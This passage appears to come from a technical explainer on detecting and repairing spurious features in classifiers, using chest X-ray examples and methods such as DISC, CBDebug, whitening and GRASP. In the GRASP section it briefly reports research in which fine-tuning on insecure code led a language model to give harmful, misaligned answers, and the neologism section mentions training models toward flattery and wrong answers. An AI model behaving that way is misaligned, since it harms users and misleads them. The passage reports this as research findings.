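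Both research groups also tested their methods on skin lesion photographs with seven known cues, including rulers, ink marks and gel bubbles. The cues are so misleading in the test images that ordinary classifiers rank the images worse than random guessing would. DISC raised the AUC from 0.364 to 0.551, and CBDebug, with the language model as judge, raised it from 0.393 to 0.580, so both ended only a little above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

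DISC's assumption that misleading features are unstable can fail in two ways. If every cat in the data is on a bed, the bed never varies and DISC won't flag it, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. SHIFT handles that case because a person judges what the features mean. Real evidence can also appear inconsistently, so a lung edge might look as unstable as a drain by DISC's measure.

### Checking the repair

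A repaired classifier needs the same tests that exposed the fault, because a change in the weights shows only that someone changed the weights.

If the team has test images labelled for the cue, it should first report worst-group accuracy, along with the number of images in the group and results from several training runs, given how much CBDebug's results varied. The next step is to repeat the counterfactual test with the same edits as before. In the invented example, adding a drain to 320 X-rays that the classifier had called healthy changed 240 answers, a spurious score of 0.75. Suppose that after the repair it changes 90 of 320, or 0.28. The repair has helped, but part of the classifier still detects drains. The team should also repeat the test that erases drains from images of collapsed lungs. Enouen and Galhotra judged their repairs by group accuracy and lists of top concepts, neither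 of which involves changing the cue itself.

A simple way to find substitutes for a deleted feature is to correlate each remaining feature with it on the training data, then check which of the correlated features gained weight after retraining. If the weight on "portable scan" rose from 0.5 to 1.8 after "chest drain" was deleted, "portable scan" is probably a substitute, since patients with drains are often too ill to leave their beds for a scan.

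Wu and colleagues removed concepts from DISC's list to test how readily it found substitutes. Without "bed" and "sofa", the concepts it found most suspicious for cats changed from "wrinkle", "bed" and "curtain" to "fireplace", "bedrooms" and "paisley". Without "bamboo" and "forest", the most suspicious concepts for landbirds became "canopy", "ground" and "plant". Worst-group accuracy fell by less than a percentage point in both cases. DISC can therefore tolerate gaps in its list, because a neighbouring concept can stand in for a missing one. But deleting a single concept from a classifier may not be enough, because the classifier can use the same neighbours. Wu and colleagues also found on two datasets that when they fixed the list of suspect concepts at the start of training, correlations with other concepts could grow stronger as those with the listed concepts weakened. The search for suspect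 concepts therefore has to be repeated after each round of retraining.

Reviewers should check the new top concepts as carefully as the old ones. After CBDebug, the background concepts in the top five for waterbirds were replaced by a duck-like body, a hooked seabird beak, and orange wings, eyes and nape. All five describe parts of a bird, but few waterbirds are orange, so a reviewer should check whether a sunset over the sea affects the score for "orange wings". The problem is clearer in the celebrity photographs. CBDebug removed "male face", which the original model had used as evidence of dark hair, but the new top five included "granite", "mirror" and "house" alongside "dark color" and "eyebrow".

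### What a repair can cost

Correcting a classifier can lower its average accuracy. On the celebrity photographs, CBDebug with GPT-3.5-turbo choosing the concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Some loss is normal when the test data contain the same correlation as the training data. But reweighting alone lowered average accuracy by only 2.3 points and reached 53.3% on the worst group, so the altered images probably caused most of the loss. On Waterbirds, DISC lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.8%.

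Deleting a feature that should count may harm a classifier in ways that its accuracy doesn't show. Skirzyński and colleagues forced the weight on "has knees" to zero in their robot model. The rule does use knees, but the model detected them no better than chance, so a developer might reasonably have dismissed the concept. Before any corrections, the model with the zero weight was more accurate. But when a perfect annotator corrected every concept, it gained only 1 to 2 points, against about 8 for the model that had kept the weight, because the most useful correction could no longer affect its predictions.

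Correcting a classifier can also move errors from one group of people to another. Khani and Liang (2021), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, analysed this mathematically for linear models with more inputs than training examples. For example, suppose the right answer is 2a + 2b + 2c and a cue s equals a + 2b − 2c. The only training example has a = 1 and b = c = 0, so s = 1 and the answer is 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. With the cue available, a and s each get a weight of 1. Without it, a gets a weight of 2. Removing the cue therefore increases the error for people who have only b nonzero, from 0 to 2b in size. It reduces the error for people who have only c nonzero, from 4c to 2c.

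| Person | Right answer | Prediction with the cue | Prediction without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Removing the cue halves the error for people like the one in the lower row but creates an error for people like the one in the upper row. For the latter, the cue happened to stand in for b, which the model had never learned. Worst-group accuracy would show only an improvement, since the largest error falls from 4 to 2. A team therefore has to compare every group's results before and after the repair, including groups unrelated to the original complaint, and the people accountable for the classifier must decide whether the trade-off is acceptable.

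## When a feature is hard to name

A reviewer can object to a feature called "chest drain" because they know that doctors insert a drain after the diagnosis. When nobody can put a feature into words, the reviewer can't draw on this kind of knowledge, and so has no grounds for approving or rejecting it. Features can be hard to name for several reasons, which call for different responses.

Sometimes people can see a pattern but have no short word for it. Suppose technicians at one hospital ask patients to roll their shoulders forward for X-rays, and a feature responds to the resulting outline of collarbones and shoulder blades. Anyone who had studied ten of these X-rays could recognize the pattern in another. But a person or language model asked to name the feature will probably call it "upper chest", and the reviewer will approve the feature as anatomy even though it identifies the hospital.

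Other patterns are invisible, or nearly so, such as a slight blur or the faint noise that each X-ray machine adds to its images. A network can learn one scanner's noise if that scanner took most of the pictures of sick patients. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that patterns people cannot see can also be genuine evidence. If the label y is +1 or −1 and the feature f has a mean of 0, they call f useful when the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is fragile, or "non-robust", when the average of

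min y·f(x + δ), over all changes δ up to a set small size

is negative, so that changes too slight to notice can turn the feature against the label.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) tests whether a network can learn from patterns that people can't see. The researchers used photographs of ten kinds of object. For each photograph, they chose a class at random, changed the pixels imperceptibly until a trained network predicted that class, and relabelled the photograph to match. To a person, about nine in ten of the new labels were wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these photographs classified about 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. A reviewer can't decide by looking whether a classifier should rely on such a pattern, and example images may even be misleading. If a feature responds to noise from one hospital's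 scanner, and that hospital mostly treats old people, the reviewer will probably name the feature "elderly patient".

A meaning can also be spread over many features. Suppose that 50 features each shift by 0.4 standard deviations when an image comes from scanner B, and otherwise vary independently. Any one of them separates scanner B's images from the others with an AUC of only 0.61, so the images that activate it most strongly show no consistent pattern. The average of all 50 features has an AUC of 0.98. A reviewer who goes through the features one by one will end up with 50 vague names and miss the scanner. The features have to be tested as a group, which requires knowing which scanner took each image.

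A model may sort inputs into a category that people do not use. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. In 2017, OpenAI described one unit in a language model as a "sentiment neuron" because its value tracked whether a text was positive. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would rather call its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. A reviewer who uses the familiar word will overlook those differences, but rejecting every unfamiliar category may mean discarding a real pattern that people have not noticed.

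A sorting test helps tell these cases apart. A participant sees ten images that activate the feature strongly and ten that don't, then sorts 20 new images. Someone who guesses will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. People who succeed immediately can see the pattern and lack only a word for it. If they fail at first but improve with practice, they may be learning a new category. If they never improve, the pattern may be invisible or spread over several features, and the next step is to repeat the test with images chosen by the summed activation of a group of features.

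### Measuring what the names leave out

A reviewer who cannot name everything can still measure how much of the classifier the names cover. For a linear decision layer, the score splits into two parts:

score(x) = b + [sum of wᵢ·hᵢ over the named features] + r(h(x))

The remainder r(h(x)) is everything the unnamed features add to the score. We can measure its effect by comparing the classifier's accuracy before and after replacing it with its average over all inputs. Using the average keeps the overall balance between classes roughly the same.

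Average accuracy alone can be falsely reassuring. In the earlier invented example, a classifier relied on a hospital tag that agreed with the diagnosis in 950 of 1,000 X-rays. Suppose the named features are all sound and the tag is in the remainder.

| X-rays | With the remainder | Without the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Tag and diagnosis agree (950) | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Tag and diagnosis conflict (50) | 20.0% | 80.0% |
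| All (1,000) | 94.1% | 92.0% |

The remainder adds only 2.1 points of accuracy, so the names seem to explain nearly everything. But it holds the whole fault.

A team that does not know about the tag cannot produce the first two rows, but it can list the images whose prediction changes when it removes the remainder. Based on these figures, the list would contain at least 81 images, 51 from the first group and 30 from the second. If it contains exactly 81, the conflicting cases make up 37% of the list but only 5% of the collection, so a reviewer is much more likely to notice the tag in the list.

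The split can also help check individual predictions. If the remainder has always stayed between -0.8 and 0.8 on a large sample, and the constant and named features give a score of 2.1, the remainder is very unlikely to have decided the answer, as long as the input resembles the sample.

### What ten features leave out of a medical image

In Wesp and colleagues' study of CT and MRI images, ten sparse features kept 87.8% of BiomedParse's AUC and 82.4% of DINOv3's. If we count only the gain over guessing, they kept 73% for BiomedParse (0.296 of 0.407) and 61% for DINOv3.

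The missing 0.111 of AUC in BiomedParse leaves plenty of room for a fault. Suppose that a classifier with ten sound features has an AUC of 0.80, and that a tag appears on a tenth of the sick patients and on no healthy ones. A classifier that also used the tag would rank those patients above every healthy one, and its AUC would rise to

0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.82

A cue that settles the diagnosis for one sick patient in ten therefore adds only 0.02, so five such cues could account for the gap.

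Wesp and colleagues' method for choosing which features to name would also tend to leave out features that respond to a scanner's noise. For each feature, they took the ten images that activated it most and scored how much the lists of organs in those images overlapped and how far the organs were concentrated on a few kinds. They then named the 100 features with the best scores. A feature that responded to one scanner would be active on heads, knees and abdomens, so it would score badly and not be named.

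Even the names of those 100 features varied in quality. A second run of the vision-language model had to pick each feature's true description from five, with the other four taken from randomly chosen features. It ranked the true one first for 70 of the BiomedParse features and 83 of the DINOv3 features, compared with 20 expected from guessing. Because the wrong descriptions were chosen at random, a roughly correct description was often enough to rank first.

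With a sparse autoencoder, the remainder also includes the contribution of the reconstruction error e:

r = [sum of the contributions of unnamed features] + w·e

In the study by Wesp and colleagues, the autoencoders missed 6% to 11% of the variation in BiomedParse's representations and 16% to 35% in DINOv3's. Even a small error in the representation can cause a large error in the score. Suppose the representation varies by 100 units, the autoencoder misses 6 of them, and the decision layer uses only one direction, which accounts for 4 of the 100. If 3 of the 6 missing units lie in that direction, the error accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the score.

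The team should therefore run the classifier twice, once on the original representation and once on the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and examine the predictions that change. Reconstruction quality is a poor substitute for this test. DINOv3's autoencoders reconstructed less accurately than BiomedParse's, yet the best of them preserved more of the original performance.

### Showing examples instead of a word

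If people can see the pattern, the simplest response is to show them the images instead of naming it. In Enouen and Galhotra's repair study, students agreed far more often about which image patches were spurious than about which concept names were, although the patches and names came from different models.

But examples don't show where a pattern ends. Ten X-rays of rolled shoulders from that hospital don't reveal whether the feature also responds to a patient who is merely slouching. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) uses a procedure for vision-language models that reviewers could adapt. Researchers show the model an unfamiliar object captioned with a made-up word, along with four captioned images of similar-looking things. They then show it an altered version of the object and have it fill in the missing caption. By increasing the alteration step by step, they can find the point at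 which the model stops applying the name.

A reviewer could test whether people understand a feature by altering an example in steps, asking them at each step whether it still belongs with the feature's other examples, and recording the feature's value. If people say it stops belonging at step three but the feature stays active until step eight, they have misunderstood the feature, however confident they were at the start. This method doesn't work for patterns people can't see, since they would have nothing to compare.

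### Describing a feature by what changes it

Even when a reviewer can't see the pattern a feature detects, visible edits to the image can change the feature's value. In an invented example, a reviewer takes X-rays on which feature 212 averages 0.90, applies four edits, and measures the new average.

| Edit | Feature 212 afterwards |
|---|---|
| Smooth the whole image slightly | 0.12 |
| Black out the lungs | 0.86 |
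| Black out everything except an empty corner | 0.81 |
| Replace the fine noise with noise from another hospital's scanner | 0.15 |

Nobody can see what the feature detects, but the table is enough to justify an objection. A sign of lung disease should disappear when the lungs are removed from the image, and it should not remain in an empty corner. The edit with noise from another scanner suggests that the feature responds to scanner noise. This approach can find cues that named concepts miss, such as the blurred background that TCAV failed to detect in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments.

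The description covers only the edits that someone thought to try, though, and one edit can have several effects. Smoothing also removes fine detail that matters, such as the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung, so a drop after smoothing proves little without the other rows. To test the description, a second person can use it to predict how the feature will respond to edits that weren't used to write it. If those predictions are no better than guesses, the description doesn't capture what the feature does.

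### Coining a word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose inventing new words for machine concepts. They argue that words survive when they are general enough to be useful often and specific enough to be informative, and that explanations of a model need the same level of detail. People can also combine words. Chess players can discuss a plan quickly because they share terms such as "fork" and "pin", and they would need similar terms to discuss the plans of a chess program.

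One objection to coining new words is that existing words are enough, since a longer description can cover any new concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that long descriptions stifle communication, as if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one. The objection is stronger when someone is checking a classifier, because a reviewer deciding about one feature has time to read a paragraph and needs the facts in it more than a short name for the feature.

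A second objection is that larger models will share human concepts, so the problem will disappear. The reply is that models will probably keep responding to tiny changes that people cannot reason about, and that superhuman abilities should widen the gap between models' concepts and human ones.

A made-up word protects the reviewer from being misled by a familiar one. A reviewer may approve a feature called "lung texture" without looking further, but has to look at the evidence for one called "dax" because the word itself provides none.

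So far, the learners in these trials have been language models. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught new words to a small model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they trained only the list for the new word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The training data came from 700 questions. Each ended with a request for the kind of answer the new word named, and was followed by an answer with that quality, such as flattery or brevity.

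They then asked the model what the word meant. To test its description, they replaced the word in the request with the description and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training answers each version closed on 100 new questions. Values above 100% mean the effect went beyond the training examples.

| Intended quality | New word | Model's long description | Best one-word synonym |
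|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven qualities | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Long descriptions often worked as well as the new word, which supports the objection that existing vocabulary can be enough. The exception was "like", where the new word reproduced the habit fully but the description captured less than a third of it. A reviewer who trusted the description would have missed most of what the new word did.

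Some synonyms affected the model in ways people would not expect. In an early experiment with the word for single-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut the median answer of another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Using one language model to name features and another to confirm the names is therefore risky, because a word can work for both models and still mislead people.

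Another of their experiments taught Gemma a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. People cannot see this quality. With the trained word, 67% of Gemma's answers had it, compared with 28% when the instructions contained five examples instead. A word can therefore refer to a category that nobody can describe, but learning it may take far more than a handful of examples.

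New words can also reduce the performance of models that have not learned them. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues (2024) that replacing a single word with a nearly synonymous new one almost halved machine translation performance on average. A team that uses a language model as its first reviewer should therefore give it a description and examples along with the coined word. Nobody in these trials taught people a coined word and then tested whether they could recognise new cases, as a reviewer would have to.

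### Teaching the concept to an expert

Chess provides the best evidence that people can learn a model's concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its representation that corresponded to plans, and chose the direction v that minimised

|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

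while still satisfying constraints that define the concept. They kept only directions that contained information absent from human games and that helped another AI system to find the right moves.

Four grandmasters then went through three phases:

1. They solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each.
2. They studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles.
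3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero's move before | Matched it after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

With 12 or 16 puzzles per grandmaster in each phase, these percentages amount to 13 of 52 correct answers before the lessons and 24 of 52 after. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop just to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop. The pawn move leaves the black king exposed, which helps White in a variation where it gives up its queen. The grandmaster who studied this concept missed AlphaZero's plan in all four puzzles before the lessons and found it in two of the four new ones afterward.

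The study had no comparison group, so part of the gain may come from practice or from learning that the answers tended to be unnatural moves. The new puzzles may also have been easier. But the scores may understate the learning, since the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. The teaching did not always work. One grandmaster found the right move for a concept in the first phase and chose a wrong one for the same concept in the last phase.

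Schut and colleagues also described new concepts through their links to known ones. The concept in the bishop puzzle was strongly connected to two that chess players already name, gaining space and recapturing a piece. A team could describe an unnamed X-ray feature in the same way, by measuring which named features it rises and falls with.

The puzzles counted AlphaZero's move as correct, which is reasonable because the program plays better than any human. A radiologist who learned to recognise a category that only a classifier had used would still need outside evidence, such as later scans or treatment outcomes, before accepting it. The lessons were also a favourable case, because the students were some of the best players in the world and the concepts had already been selected for being teachable.

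### Repairing a classifier without names

Some repairs remove a suspected cue without anyone naming a feature. They replace the reviewer's judgement with an assumption about what wrong associations look like.

**Retraining on balanced data**, which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2023, keeps the network's representation and fits a new decision layer on a set with equal numbers from every combination of label and cue. It requires a representation that already contains the real evidence and some data labelled for the cue. The team must know the cue but need not find the features that represent it, so the method suits a cue spread over many features. Kirichenko and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of about 93% on Waterbirds, 88% on the celebrity photographs and 75% on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI.

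*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no labels for the misleading cue. The usual penalty on large weights favors features with a wide range of values, because they need smaller weights to have the same effect. If the real evidence takes the values +1 and −1 and the cue takes +5 and −5, the classifier needs a weight of 1 on the evidence but only 0.2 on the cue. The penalty depends on the squared weights, so it is 1 for the evidence and 0.04 for the cue. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling and recombining the features until each has a variance of 1 and none are correlated.

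Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds. It also helped significantly on the celebrity photographs but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature, and that a classifier may need them to tell how two sentences relate.

Their own theory shows a second limit. In their artificial data, the cue and the evidence are equally noisy, and the formulas for the weights after whitening give the following contributions, where σ² is the variance of the noise and ρ is the correlation between cue and label:

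evidence: (1 + σ² − ρ²) / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)

cue: ρσ² / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)

If the cue matches the label in 90% of the training data, ρ is 0.8. With little noise (σ = 0.1), the evidence contributes 0.97 and the cue 0.02. With heavy noise (σ = 1), the evidence contributes 0.40 and the cue 0.24. Whitening removes the advantage the cue had from its scale, but the cue still helps a classifier predict the label when the evidence is noisy.

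**Finding the exceptions.** Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, assume that a classifier becomes biased only when the cue is stronger than the evidence. If most circles are red and most stars are purple, a purple circle will then lie closer to the average star than to the average circle. Their method works as follows:

1. Compute the average representation of each class.
2. Split each class into examples nearest to their own average and examples nearer to another class's average.
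3. Take the midpoint between the averages of these two subgroups as the class's corrected average.
4. Learn one rescaling of the features that moves all examples towards their corrected averages, then retrain the decision layer.

In Li and colleagues' mathematical model, the evidence has size 1, the cue has size B, and the cue matches the label with probability p. The split is exact when (2p − 1)·B² exceeds 1. With p = 0.95, the cue needs to be only slightly stronger than the evidence (B above 1.05), but with p = 0.6 it needs to be more than twice as strong. On image and text benchmarks, they report worst-group accuracy more than 20% better than with standard training. In real data, an example near the wrong class average may also be mislabelled or unusual, and the method would treat it as evidence of a cue.

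**Blocking the dominant change.** Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, address faults that a language model picks up during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and records the change ΔW to each weight matrix. It finds the pair of directions u and v that accounts for the largest part of ΔW, then discards the result and fine-tunes again from the start. This time it removes that part from every gradient g:

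g − (uᵀ·g·v)·u·vᵀ

The method rests on three assumptions. The unwanted trait pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, the real task is varied enough to spread its changes over many directions, and the trait surprises the original model, so its push is much larger than the task's. If the trait's average push is R times the task's and the task spreads over n directions, the match between the direction found and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least about

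1 − 2/(R·√n)

when there are plenty of training examples. With R = 5 and n = 25, this is 0.92. With R = 1 and n = 4, it is 0 and guarantees nothing.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on datasets where they expected these assumptions to hold. In one, training a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, 59.1% of its answers to those questions were misaligned, or 4.0% when the researchers left out incoherent ones. GRASP reduced both figures to 0, and the model still did the coding task almost as often (92.3% against 93.9%). In another, training on mostly right-leaning financial posts raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP, it rose only to 0.397.

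Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not test classifiers, where the assumptions may fail. A network that learns a single diagnosis has a narrow task, so the largest change could be the one that detects the edge of the collapsed lung. The theorem would then give no guarantee, but the procedure would still block that change unless someone stopped it. They recommend inspecting the direction and using knowledge of the field to decide whether to remove it, but this again requires a person who can tell what the direction means.

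### What a team loses when nobody can judge the removal

Each of these assumptions can lead a method to discard real evidence. Li and colleagues point out that if simple features count as spurious, a method that works for recognising coloured digits will fail when the task is to name the colour. Their own assumption has a similar weakness, since the strongest feature in an X-ray may be a genuine sign of disease.

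A team that can't name the suspected cue also loses the usual ways to check a repair. It has no groups to compare, so it sees only average accuracy, which often falls even after a successful repair. A good repair and a harmful one can therefore look the same. The team can't run a counterfactual test on the cue or record a reason for removing it either.

A team can recover part of this by using the repair to find candidate features. Suppose that whitening changes a classifier's answer on 60 of 1,000 X-rays, and hospital records show that 45 of the 60 came from one scanner. If that scanner took 20% of all the images, about 12 would be expected by chance. The team can then transfer that scanner's noise onto other X-rays and measure how many predictions change. If many do, the team can name the scanner's noise as a cue, even though nobody can see it.
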